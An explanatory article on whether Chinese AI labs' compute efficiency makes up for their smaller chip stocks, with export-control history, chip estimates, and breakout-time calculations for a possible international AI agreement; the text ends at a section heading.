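# Chinese AI labs' compute efficiency as an offset to fewer chips

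## Background: chips, training compute and breakout time

Compute efficiency is how much capability an AI developer gets from a given amount of computation. It became an international policy question because Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Alibaba (which makes the Qwen models) keep releasing systems close to the best American ones, even though China has far fewer advanced AI chips than the United States. The United States has restricted sales of these chips to Chinese buyers since October 2022. Some observers credit better engineering for the Chinese companies' results, while others suspect that the companies copy American models or use chips missing from the usual counts.

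How far efficiency can offset having fewer chips matters for arms control as well as trade. Under several proposals for an international agreement on AI, inspectors would count each country's chips, and negotiators would use the total to estimate how quickly that country could train a dangerous system if it broke the agreement. That estimate depends on how much computing the chips can deliver and how much the system would take to train.

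### How a model uses chip time

A large language model is a set of numbers, called parameters, that turn a passage of text into a prediction of what comes next. Developers start with random parameters and run trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) through the model. After each batch of predictions, the chips compare the predicted tokens with the real ones and adjust the parameters slightly. This main training run takes weeks or months on thousands of chips working in sync.

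The next stage, post-training, includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. In fine-tuning, developers continue training the model on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as good answers to questions. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a scoring program grades the attempts, and the chips adjust the parameters to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Reinforcement learning uses chip time both to generate the attempts, often many for each task, and to compute the adjustments.

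A finished model still needs chips to generate answers, and developers call the computing this takes inference compute. Each token requires another pass through the model's parameters, so a model that writes out long reasoning before it answers can use many times as much compute as one that answers immediately. Inference competes for chips with training and with the experiments that precede the final training run, which produces the released model.

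The usual measure of all this work is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation by a chip. For the main run on text, a simple rule gives the total:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

The six is the number of FLOP per active parameter per token. Making a prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP, and working out how to change the parameters afterwards takes about twice as much, another 4. Only active parameters count because mixture-of-experts models consist of many sub-networks and use only a few of them for each token, and the unused parameters need almost no arithmetic. A model with 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens therefore needs about 3.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

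A second formula gives the supply:

FLOP delivered = chips × peak speed × utilisation × seconds

A chip's peak speed is the rate at which it could compute if it were never idle. The H100, a 2022 chip from the American company Nvidia that serves as the standard unit, has a peak of 989 trillion FLOP per second, according to *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), a newsletter from the research group Epoch AI. In practice, chips are sometimes idle until data arrives from their own memory or from other chips. Utilisation is the share of the peak that a workload achieves. Blablová and Rahman cite tests in which H100s reached 70 to 75% of their peak on large matrix multiplications alone. Utilisation over a whole training run is lower, and 40% is typical. At that rate, 2,000 H100s deliver about 6.8 × 10²² FLOP a day and can train the model in the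 example in 53 days.

Countries own many kinds of chip, so analysts convert them all into H100-equivalents. The simplest conversion uses peak speed, here with the figures that Blablová and Rahman list for 16-bit arithmetic, a common number format in training:

| Chip | Designer | Year | Peak speed (trillion FLOP per second) | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | Nvidia | 2020 | 312 | 0.32 |
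| H100 | Nvidia | 2022 | 989 | 1 |
| B200 | Nvidia | 2024 | 2,250 | 2.3 |
| Ascend 910B | Huawei | 2022 | 376 | 0.38 |
| Ascend 910C | Huawei | 2024 | 752 | 0.76 |

Converting Huawei chips into H100 equivalents is imprecise. DeepSeek tested the Ascend 910C and found about 60% of an H100's performance, while the chip's specifications imply 76%. Analysts who agree on the number of Huawei chips can therefore differ by about a quarter on their H100 equivalent, depending on which figure they use. Memory speed and the links between chips also affect performance, and their effects differ between training and inference.

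### Compute efficiency and effective compute

Suppose a second developer finds a training method that produces an equally good model with 1.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, half of what the first developer spent. The second developer's compute efficiency is then twice the first's. Effective compute puts the two on one scale:

effective compute = physical FLOP × compute efficiency relative to a fixed reference method

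Measured against the first developer's method, both runs have an effective compute of 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations, although the second developer's run performed half that many. The second developer can finish in a little over 26 days on the same 2,000 chips, or in 53 days on 1,000.

Better utilisation also saves chip time by getting more FLOP per second out of each chip, while the number of FLOP the model needs stays the same. Utilisation cannot exceed 100%, so a developer who starts at 40% can gain at most a factor of 2.5. Compute efficiency has no such obvious ceiling. It is also much harder to express as one number, because a method may help a lot in a large run but hardly at all in a small one, or improve a model's mathematics but not its other skills.

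### What China may buy, and what it buys

The American controls began in October 2022 with a ban on exporting to China any AI chip as capable as the A100 or better, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations. Nvidia responded with the H800, an H100 with slower links between chips, which the US government banned a year later. Nvidia then offered the H20, which has less than a sixth of the processing power of its H200. The Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20 in April 2025, which froze orders, and Nvidia announced in July that it would get the licences. In December 2025 the Trump administration said it would allow sales of the H200, which has the H100's arithmetic speed and faster memory. The resulting rule, published in the Federal Register (2026) on 15 January, replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case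 review for chips up to about that level. One condition is that a seller's shipments of a product to China may not exceed half its shipments of that product to customers in the United States. Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, such as the B200, remain banned. Chinese companies could also rent chips abroad that they were not allowed to buy, but a rule in force since 19 November 2026, described in Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), restricts this. Exporters now need a licence for chips going to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know it will supply Chinese-headquartered customers with more than a threshold amount of computing. The threshold works out at roughly 760 H100s. Data centres that already supply such customers with more than this have 90 days to obtain a licence.

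Washington has approved ten Chinese companies to buy H200s, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, but few of the chips arrive. This has largely been because Beijing, which wants to reduce its dependence on American technology, has restricted imports. Chinese officials told companies in July that they could buy limited quantities, possibly fewer than 200,000 chips in all, according to *China to let AI firms buy Nvidia H200s, Information says* (The Straits Times, 2026). By early November about 600,000 H200s sat in Hong Kong without import approval, while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each, sources told Reuters (*Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*, AsiaOne, 2026). Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips of the H200's generation to China in the quarter to 25 October but has since stopped shipping them,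 without giving a reason (*Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*, Reuters, 2026). ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than 3 million RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, which are weaker and need no exemption. They also buy Huawei's chips. Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November and left the dispute over chips open (Ng, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, 2026).

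### How large the two stocks are

No government publishes a count of its country's AI chips, so every national figure is an estimate. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* includes an October 2026 estimate that draws on customs records. It found that 72% of the AI computing capacity installed since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including the chips China makes itself, a ratio of about seven to one. A May 2026 estimate put China's deployable stock at about an eighth of America's, which is close agreement for figures of this kind.

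Absolute numbers are less certain. In April 2026, Epoch AI put its median estimate of chips smuggled into China through 2025 at 660,000 H100-equivalents, roughly a third of the country's total. That implies a total of about 2 million. But the estimate for smuggled chips ranges from 290,000 to 1.6 million. If the number of other chips is held fixed, China's total at the end of 2025 could be anywhere from about 1.6 million to 2.9 million. Multiplying the central figure of 2 million by the ratios of seven or eight gives an American stock of about 14 to 16 million H100-equivalents. This is only a rough guide to scale, because the ratios and the Chinese total refer to different dates.

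Without imports, the gap would widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. McGuire, who argues for keeping the controls, estimates 4% for 2026 and 2% for 2027, using assumptions about Huawei's output that he considers generous. China's total therefore depends heavily on decisions that either government could reverse in a week. The 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong equal nearly a third of the central estimate for China's stock at the end of 2025, so including them would greatly change an inspector's count.

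A national total also doesn't show how the chips are distributed. Five American companies own more than two-thirds of the world's AI computing capacity. Blablová and Rahman note that China's supply of domestically made chips is split among dozens of developers. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A single training run works best on chips in one place, so no Chinese company can today use anything like the national stock. But a government that had decided to break an agreement could order companies to pool their chips, so the national total is the sensible starting point for that case.

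### Compute caps and breakout time

A compute cap is an agreed limit on computing for AI. It can limit the FLOP used to train any one model or the number of chips each party holds. Proposals set the limit at different levels. Inspectors can check a limit on holdings by counting chips, but to check a limit on training runs they must find out what the chips are being used for.

Breakout time is the time a party would need to reach a forbidden AI capability after it began to break an agreement. The term comes from nuclear arms control, where it means the time a country needs to produce enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb. Before the 2015 nuclear deal, American officials put Iran's breakout time at two to three months. Negotiators wanted to extend it to at least one year, long enough for other countries to detect a violation and respond, so they cut the number of centrifuges enriching uranium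 to 5,060 and limited the stock of enriched uranium to 300 kilograms. They could calculate the effect of these limits because physics determines how much enrichment work a bomb requires, and they knew roughly how much of that work each type of centrifuge could do.

The equivalent calculation for AI combines the two sides of the ledger:

breakout time ≈ FLOP needed ÷ (chips × peak speed × utilisation)

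Suppose a forbidden system would need 10²⁷ FLOP with the reference method, and a country's chips run at 40% utilisation. Negotiators who want a breakout time of one year should let that country keep about 80,000 H100-equivalents. If its developers have a method that needs half the FLOP, the breakout time drops to six months, even though the inspectors' count of 80,000 is still correct.

The comparison with uranium fails here because the FLOP needed for a given capability fall as methods improve, and they may fall sooner for one country than for another. A chip count alone may therefore not measure a country's breakout time. With a chip stock an eighth the size of America's, China would need eight times America's compute efficiency to match its breakout time, at equal utilisation. A smaller advantage would shorten China's breakout time but leave it longer than America's. An advantage that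 American developers could copy within months would shorten both countries' times.

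## The view that efficiency makes up for missing chips

Some analysts believe that Chinese developers have made up for much of their chip shortage by getting more out of each chip. Azeem Azhar and Hannah Petrovic, who write the newsletter Exponential View, estimate that Chinese labs get 4 to 7 times as much capability from a unit of compute as scaling laws predict. Scaling laws are formulas, fitted to past training runs, that predict a model's performance from its training compute and data. Their article, which Huxiu published in Chinese translation as *中国AI，或许正在重演丰田逆袭底特律的剧本* (2026), draws on a group tour of 14 AI and robotics companies in Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba. At every lab, they heard that there was not enough compute. They compare the labs to Toyota, which learned to build cars more cheaply than Detroit could because its steel was expensive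 and it had little capital.

Others had made the argument without putting a number on it. In January 2025, nine days after DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1, Brookings' *DeepSeek shows the limits of US export controls on AI chips* (2025) argued that "scarcity fosters innovation", because companies with plenty of compute feel less pressure to use it well. Brendan Burke, a semiconductor analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, said in Osmonbekov's *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (2026) that Chinese labs found a more efficient way for models to handle long texts "instead of just throwing more compute at an inefficient technique", as American labs had at first.

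### Where the 4-to-7-times figure comes from

Azhar and Petrovic start by comparing the two countries' usable compute. The American AI industry had three times as much as China's in 2023 and nearly eight times as much by early 2026. At the end of 2025, Chinese labs had about as much as American labs had two years earlier. Some of that compute was used to serve customers, and ByteDance's chatbot Doubao alone has 100 million daily users. If half of China's compute goes to inference, the rest roughly equals what American labs had in mid-2023, when they used most of their chips for training. That puts China two to two and a half years behind in training compute.

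If both countries trained models equally efficiently, and efficiency never changed, Chinese models should also be at least two years behind. DeepSeek puts the actual lag at three to six months, and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) puts it at eight months. Azhar and Petrovic attribute the difference to efficiency.

Their figures are enough to reproduce the range. If American compute at the end of 2025 was eight times China's, and China's equalled America's of two years before, then American compute grew eightfold in 24 months. With both lags in months:

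efficiency ratio = 8^((compute lag − capability lag) ÷ 24)

At the end of 2025, Chinese labs could match American models from about April 2025, a capability lag of 8 months. When American labs made those models, they had 4 to 7 times as much compute as Chinese labs had at the end of 2025. The ratio is 4.0 if the compute lag is 24 months and 6.7 if it is 30 months.

### How far behind Chinese models are

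The calculation depends on the capability lag, and published values range from under two months to more than a year. The usual method is to take the best Chinese model and ask how long ago an American model first did as well. This requires a single scale for models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index provides one by estimating how hard each benchmark is and how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones, then finding the score for each model that best predicts all its results. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones on this index by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to 14. For example, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 144.6 when it came out on 1 December 2025. OpenAI's o3, released that April, scored 146.8, so DeepSeek was at least seven and a half months behind.

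These scores are uncertain by about three points either way. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) calculates in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that OpenAI and Moonshot each gain about 14 points a year, so three points equal about two and a half months of progress.

More recent estimates differ by a factor of two. Sebastian Raschka calculated in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was about three months behind the best publicly available closed models. In October, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models were six to seven months behind in cybersecurity.

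Much of this disagreement comes from the choice of tests. When Moonshot released an earlier model, Kimi K3, in July 2026, scaling01 measured its lag at about one and a half months on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis, whose scores Raschka also used, and about five months on Epoch AI's index. The Artificial Analysis index gives 58% of its weight to short coding problems and to agent tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools. Kimi K3 is strong at both. Epoch AI's tests include very hard mathematics, where Kimi K3 scored below GPT-5.2 Pro, a seven-month-old American model. None of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published for Kimi K3 covered cybersecurity.

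The measured gap also depends on which American model is used. Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations in April 2026, so comparisons with publicly available models leave it out. According to scaling01's projection, Chinese models will reach its level in March 2027, 11 months after American models did. An agreement on dangerous systems would have to consider each country's best model, whether or not it is publicly available, and on that basis China is further behind than public rankings suggest.

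### What remains after allowing for a later start

The 4-to-7-times figure compares Chinese methods at the end of 2025 with American methods from about eight months earlier, and American developers kept improving theirs in those months. Second Thoughts' *China’s DeepSeek Adds a Weird New Data Point to The AI Race* made the same point about an earlier comparison, arguing that DeepSeek had an easier job with V3 than OpenAI had with GPT-4 because methods had advanced so much since March 2023.

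Common estimates of how fast training methods improve range from three to five times a year, or 2.1 to 2.9 times over eight months. Dividing the calculated range of 4.0 to 6.7 by this factor gives 1.4 to 3.2, a better estimate of how much more efficient Chinese labs are than American labs on the same date.

The two-year lag that Azhar and Petrovic expected also shrinks when improving methods are counted. An eightfold increase in two years means American compute grows about 2.8 times a year. If methods also improve three to five times a year, effective compute grows 8.5 to 14 times a year. A country with identical methods and an eighth of the chips would be only 9 to 12 months behind. The larger gap in training compute, after deducting inference, would put it 12 to 15 months behind. The measured lag of seven or eight months is still shorter, so Chinese labs seem to have some advantage, but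 a much smaller one than the headline figure suggests.

How much smaller depends on which capability lag is right, so the table applies the same formula to three of the published values. Each range assumes a compute lag of 24 months at the low end and 30 months at the high end.

| Capability lag | Chinese efficiency relative to earlier American methods | Chinese efficiency relative to American methods of the same date |
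|---|---|---|
| 3 months (Raschka) | 6.2 to 10.4 | 4.1 to 7.9 |
| 5 months (scaling01, on Epoch AI's index) | 5.2 to 8.7 | 2.7 to 5.5 |
| 8 months (CAISI) | 4.0 to 6.7 | 1.4 to 3.2 |

The lags come from different dates and the compute gap is from the end of 2025, so the table is mainly useful for showing how much the result depends on the lag. Efficiency offsets more than half of the chip deficit with the shortest lag and perhaps a quarter with CAISI's.

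The compute figures are uncertain too. The assumption that half of China's compute goes to inference rests partly on an estimate that Chinese users consumed about 9 quadrillion tokens in February 2026, against 4 quadrillion for the main Western providers. The Chinese translator pointed out that the Chinese figure is more than twice the official rate for March. American companies have also moved chips from training to serving customers since 2023, so deducting inference compute only for China inflates the top of the range. Chinese companies also still train their leading models largely on Blackwell-class chips that they reach through offshore partners, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026). Azhar and Petrovic include data centres in Malaysia and Singapore, but if Chinese labs had twice the training compute assumed, their apparent efficiency would be half as large.

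Comparing companies instead of countries strengthens Azhar and Petrovic's argument. They use national totals, but individual companies train the models, and China splits its chips among many more developers. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Zhipu combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). A Chinese company that stays within a few months of a rival that spends so much more may be more efficient than the national ratio implies.

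Comparing individual models avoids some of these problems, and Epoch AI has estimated training compute for several. Alibaba released a Qwen3 reasoning model in July 2025, and OpenAI released the open-weight gpt-oss-120b eleven days later. Each took a little under 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. The Qwen model scored 145.3 and OpenAI's scored 139.6, which counts in Alibaba's favour, since neither company had the benefit of a later start. But the uncertainty ranges overlap, and OpenAI's best model was the closed GPT-5, which came out two days after gpt-oss-120b and scored 150. American companies also differ from one another. By Epoch AI's rough guesses, xAI's Grok 4 took more than seven times as much compute as GPT-5, yet it scored lower. When two American companies differ that much, it is hard to treat a factor of two or three between countries as a national trait.

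### Whether benchmarks flatter the follower

All these figures rely on benchmark scores, which may overstate how well followers' models perform in general use. Followers know which tests the leaders publicise and can use reinforcement learning to train for similar tasks. Epoch AI adds that this may be especially true of models trained on a stronger model's outputs. Scores also don't account for the computing a model uses to achieve them. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and, according to scaling01, reasons less efficiently than American models. If the true lag in general ability were 12 months, the same calculation would put Chinese efficiency at between 0.6 and 1.6 times that of American methods on the same date, so Chinese labs might have no efficiency advantage.

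Azhar and Petrovic treat benchmark scores as an imperfect guide, because developers can game them, and also point to what customers do. The American company Cursor, for example, built one of its coding models on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. DeepSeek charges $0.43 per million input tokens and $0.87 per million output tokens for V4-Pro. Anthropic charges 11 times as much for input and 28 times as much for output for Claude Opus 4.6, which they consider comparable in some respects. Subsidies don't seem to explain DeepSeek's prices, since Zhipu, another Chinese lab, claims a gross margin of 50%. Ameya Kanitkar, a co-founder of Larridin, which measures how companies use AI, told Osmonbekov that Chinese models do a reasonable job on around 75% of the engineering tasks Larridin tracks, at a fifth of the cost.

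This is good evidence that the models are useful and cheap to run, but weaker evidence about training, because a low price reflects inference costs and the seller's margin. A model can be cheap to run even if it was expensive to train. Kanitkar also said that American models keep an advantage on the most complex tasks, which matter most for a dangerous capability.

### Whether scarcity caused the efficiency

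Brookings and Burke argue that the chip shortage produced Chinese labs' efficiency advantage. If they are right, an agreement that capped each country's chips would push developers everywhere to use compute more efficiently, and breakout times would shrink faster than negotiators had planned.

The timing is consistent with the idea that export controls pushed Chinese labs to become more efficient. The World Economic Forum (2025) described a burst of improvisation in China after the controls began, and researchers at the labs say compute is their main constraint. But the controls are only one reason for the shortage. Azhar and Petrovic report that Chinese AI start-ups raised $12.4 billion in 2025, while American ones raised $285 billion. The Chinese start-ups would therefore have had far fewer chips even in an open market. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* names both export controls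 and smaller budgets as causes, as does Kyle Chan in testimony for Brookings. Azhar and Petrovic also credit two factors that don't depend on American policy: fierce competition between Chinese labs and their habit of publishing methods, which spreads a good idea from one company to the others within about a year.

Researchers cannot compare DeepSeek's efficiency before and after the export controls. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* dates the lab's founding to 2023, after the controls began, and its parent company, High-Flyer, had already stockpiled Nvidia A100s. Comparisons with ByteDance and Mistral look more promising, though both companies disclose too little about their training compute for outsiders to make them well. ByteDance has more money and compute than other Chinese developers, so if scarcity drives efficiency, it should get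 less capability from each FLOP than DeepSeek or Moonshot does. Mistral, a French company, has a small budget but can buy any Nvidia chip. If it were as efficient as the Chinese labs, small budgets would be enough to explain their efficiency. If it were much less efficient, the case that the controls caused their efficiency would be stronger.

A change in chip supply would also test why labs economise. If Beijing released the H200s now waiting in Hong Kong, labs that economise only because chips are scarce would have less reason to continue, while labs competing on price would carry on. Beijing's own import restrictions complicate this test because they cause part of the current shortage.

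Scarcity can also slow the search for better methods. AI companies spend most of their compute on experiments, as Epoch AI notes, and a lab with fewer chips can try fewer ideas. Understanding AI's *A big lesson of my China visit*, written after a tour of Chinese labs, concludes that compute shortages are holding Chinese AI back. A lab can use each chip more efficiently and still achieve less in total. At a meeting of leading Chinese developers, Tang Jie of Zhipu proposed judging models by the intelligence gained per unit of resources, but also warned that the gap with American models "may not have narrowed", according to Geopolitechs' *A Coversation between China's Big Four in Foundation Models*.

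## The view that the number of chips still decides

Other analysts accept that Chinese labs use their chips well but think that the side with more chips will stay ahead anyway. They argue that a better method multiplies what a developer gets from its chips, so the developer with the most chips gains the most from it. RAND's *DeepSeek's Lesson* (2025) made this case about two weeks after DeepSeek released R1. In *DeepSeek*, his April 2025 testimony to a House subcommittee, Gregory Allen saw some merit in the claim that the export controls had failed, but rejected the claim that high-performance AI does not need huge numbers of advanced chips. McGuire goes further and argues that computing power is the only basis for the American lead, because China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity. Epoch AI concluded in its April 2026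 essay that labs with a tenth of their rivals' compute probably cannot make up the whole difference, but warned that the evidence was limited.

### Efficiency as a multiplier

Suppose one lab has 100,000 chips and another has 10,000 but gets four times as much out of each. The smaller lab then has the equivalent of 40,000 chips, which narrows the gap from tenfold to 2.5-fold. Its efficiency also makes each extra chip worth more, so another 10,000 would bring it to the equivalent of 80,000. But if the larger lab adopts the same method, the gap at the original chip counts is tenfold again. Allen says American companies already knew some of the techniques that made DeepSeek famous and had kept them private.

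The history of the field fits this view. According to RAND, the computing power needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months over 12 years, a 262,000-fold reduction. Developers still kept using more compute, and McGuire puts the growth for frontier training runs at 4.2 times a year since 2018. Halving every eight months is a gain of 2.8 times a year, so the two trends together raise effective compute almost twelvefold annually. A lab that learned every new method immediately but never added a chip would get only the 2.8-fold gain, and would fall behind the leaders by a factor of 4.2 each year.

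### Other work that needs chips

Developers use chips for experiments as well as for the final training run, and the experiments usually take more compute. RAND compares this work to chemistry, in which researchers try many mixtures and throw most of them away. Epoch AI points out that some experiments must be large, because a method that helps a small model may do little for a big one.

Scarcity could still favour the smaller lab if it encouraged bolder ideas. Epoch AI grants that a company with enormous training runs may stick to proven methods because a failed run is so expensive. But Google and OpenAI, which have plenty of compute, developed scaling laws, reasoning models and modern language models based on the transformer, the design behind nearly all of them. RAND similarly argues that if having less compute led to better innovation, start-ups with few chips would lead the field.

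Labs also use chips to produce training data. A lab with more inference compute can generate more attempts for reinforcement learning. RAND likens this to AlphaGo, the Go program that improved by playing against itself. Epoch AI expects AI companies to run more and more copies of their best models as researchers, which could widen the capability gap even if the ratio of chips stayed the same.

Serving customers takes a larger share of a small supply of chips than of a large one. If an American lab has 100 units of compute and uses half to serve its users, and a Chinese lab has 10 units and uses eight, the American lab has 50 units left for research and training and the Chinese lab has two. A tenfold gap in total compute then becomes a 25-fold gap in compute for building the next model.

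### What Chinese lab leaders say

Leaders of Chinese labs mostly agree that chips are their main problem. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in July 2024 that the company had no short-term plans to raise money and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". Allen quoted this to a Senate subcommittee in December 2025, in *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership*, along with a similar remark by Wang Qi, then a vice-president of Tencent's cloud business. Liang has also said that the restrictions force Chinese companies to use two to four times as much computing power for the same result. Allen takes this to be the penalty for training on H800s instead of H100s. If so, counting H800s at their full arithmetic speed overstates what Chinese labs can do with them.

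Two years later Liang's message had not changed. "The biggest gap between us and the US lies in resources," he told investors, according to meeting minutes quoted by Zhang in *DeepSeek Founder Says China’s Biggest AI Gap With US Is Computing Resources*. Momentum Asia published excerpts from a document circulating online as a transcript of the four-hour meeting. Fan and Li (2026) reported in *DeepSeek said to tell backers of funding pause after viral posts* that DeepSeek then suspended its next fundraising round. They described the viral comments only as "widely attributed" to Liang.

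On the investor call, Liang put DeepSeek's computing resources at roughly 20,000 H100-equivalents, according to Digital Citizen's *DeepSeek CEO Says Huawei's AI Hardware Can Replace NVIDIA Racks*. That is about 1% of the central estimate for China's stock at the end of 2025. At 40% utilisation, 20,000 H100s would take four years to perform 10²⁷ FLOP, the size of the forbidden run in the earlier example. China's whole stock would take about 15 days, if someone could connect it all and run it at the same utilisation.

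Other leaders spoke at AGI-Next, a summit that Tsinghua University and Zhipu hosted in Beijing on 10 January 2026. Lin Junyang, then technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen team, said that American labs had 10 to 100 times as much compute as Chinese labs, and that Chinese labs used the vast majority of theirs to meet daily demand (eWeek, *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race*, 2026). His ratio is higher than the national one of seven or eight to one because China divides its chips among more companies. Tang Jie of Zhipu said the gap "may in fact be widening", since American companies keep many of their models unreleased.

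The summit also produced a much-repeated forecast that a Chinese company has a less than 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Google DeepMind within three to five years. eWeek attributes it to the speakers in general, but Particle.news' *Chinese AI Leaders See Less Than 20% Chance of Overtaking U.S* attributes it to Lin, so it may be one engineer's guess and not a consensus. Yao Shunyu, Tencent's chief AI scientist and a former OpenAI researcher, was more hopeful and thought the world's leading AI company could be Chinese by then. Yao said Chinese teams were already expert at getting the most out of few chips, but thought they lacked the willingness to take risks on a new paradigm.

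Executives have reasons to stress a shortage, because it helps them explain a weak result, raise money or argue for import permits. Liang's 2024 complaint is harder to dismiss on those grounds, since he was not seeking investment. A lab that complains of a shortage may also be highly efficient because of it. Fortune (2026) quoted Yutong Zhang, Moonshot's president, as saying that being unable simply to add compute "forced us to focus on fundamental research and efficiency".

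### Kimi K3 and the subscription pause

Moonshot's launch of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 gave both sides new evidence. Moonshot said the model performed competitively with Anthropic's Fable 5 and substantially better than OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. An independent ranking by Arena.AI put it first. According to *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, was among those who had not expected a Chinese model to come so close for another six months. Shares in the chipmaker TSMC fell 7% the day after the launch, although chip stocks were already falling.

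Three days after the launch, Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers. In a statement quoted by Shen (2026) in *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 faces GPU crunch amid US-China tech rivalry*, the company said that demand over the previous 48 hours had nearly reached its capacity. Many users had found the model noticeably slower than its top American rivals. Moonshot promised to reopen subscriptions in batches as it added chips. In the Chinese version of the statement, reproduced by 杨 (2026) in *月之暗面Kimi：算力紧缺，即日起暂停C端新用户订阅*, the company added that it would sell its coding service separately to later subscribers so that it could match computing power to demand more precisely.

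The pause is good evidence that Moonshot could not serve a popular model to everyone who wanted to pay for it. The model's size made this harder. If each of its 2.8 trillion parameters takes up one byte, a single copy fills the memory of 35 H100s before it processes any requests. Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens, less than a third of Fable 5's price but about 17 times what DeepSeek charges for V4-Pro. Moonshot released the weights on 27 July, which lets other companies serve the model on their own hardware. Kyle Chan of Brookings told Scientific American that releasing weights gives a company influence even when it lacks the chips to serve every user itself. McGuire replies that nearly all the chips able to run K3 come from American firms.

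The pause is much weaker evidence about training. Moonshot had already finished the model, so it evidently had enough chips to train it. The company also admitted that demand had far exceeded its forecast, and a company with many more chips can run short for the same reason.

An account of which chips Moonshot used would be better evidence on training. In *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, McGuire told Michael Froman (2026) that the White House says Moonshot trained K3 on banned American chips in Thailand and on data illicitly obtained from American labs. If the claim about the chips is true, K3 supports the view that the number of chips still decides, because Moonshot needed hardware that a count of chips inside China would miss. McGuire also cites a joint American and British government assessment that put K3 about six months behind American models in cyber capabilities, a longer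 lag than Moonshot's benchmarks suggest.

### A gap that should have widened

If chips decide who leads, China's capability lag should have grown along with its chip deficit. If both sides had equally good methods, the threefold deficit that Azhar and Petrovic estimate for 2023 would mean a lag of five or six months, and the nearly eightfold deficit of early 2026 would mean the nine to 12 months calculated earlier. The measured lag has instead averaged seven months since 2023, and most estimates for the Kimi K3 family are shorter.

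Defenders of the view have two answers. Epoch AI doubts the premise. It guesses that the overall gap in compute has not changed much, and that this is why the gap in capability has stayed steady. It finds the record confusing, partly because the best models in either country are not always the ones that took the most compute to train. Tang answers that public comparisons leave out the strongest American models. Anthropic's restricted Mythos Preview supports this, although outsiders cannot tell how much longer the lag would be if they could test every unreleased model.

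Both answers may be right, but they make the view hard to test on past data. Its forecasts are easier to check. McGuire predicted in the summer of 2026 that the American lead would grow within a year. In testimony to the Senate in June, Feith (2026) cited an estimate from the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, that in 2026 the United States would produce the equivalent of 6.89 million B300s, a recent Nvidia chip, and Huawei the equivalent of 62,000 to 160,000. If output stays that unequal, imports remain small and Chinese labs still keep up through 2027, the view that the number of chips decides will be hard to defend.

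### Why a secret project needs fewer chips

A government that wanted to build one dangerous system in secret would not have to sell subscriptions. It could give the chips to a single team and keep the finished model for its own use. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* supports part of this reply. It projected that the United States would have 14.3 million AI chips at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, without adjusting for quality. But it argued that what matters is whether China can concentrate enough chips for at least one lab to match the Americans, not the national totals. It judged that China could already assemble the 100,000 chips used in the largest American training runs of the time, and perhaps 300,000 to 500,000 later.

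On this view, the chips that now serve customers are a reserve that could be used for training. If half of China's compute goes to inference, the government could double training compute and halve its breakout time by redirecting all of it. If the share is 80%, which is one way to read Lin's "vast majority", the breakout time would fall to a fifth. A country may therefore be able to break out quickly even if its labs are turning away subscribers because their chips are busy.

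Using this reserve has drawbacks. Many of the chips are scattered across data centres, which makes it harder to train a model on them, although CSIS mentions reports that China already trains models across several sites. The shift would also be hard to keep secret, because Doubao's 100 million daily users and foreign governments would notice if the chatbot stopped working. A state could slow its chatbots gradually to avoid attention, but that would free the chips more slowly.

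A secret project still needs chips to run experiments and to generate attempts for reinforcement learning. How many it needs after training depends on which dangerous use is at issue. A few dozen chips can run one copy of a model the size of K3, which might be enough to plan a cyberattack. A state that wanted thousands of copies working as AI researchers would need far more, so a shortage of inference chips would be a real obstacle.

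The two sides are also partly answering different questions. Which country will lead depends on how China compares with a frontier that keeps moving, and CSIS expects a single frontier model to require millions of chips by 2030. An agreement, however, would forbid a particular capability, and the compute needed to reach a fixed capability falls over time. At the rate RAND gives, a training run that needs 300,000 chips today would need 37,500 in two years, even if China had fallen further behind the United States by then.

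## The view that the savings come from copying American models

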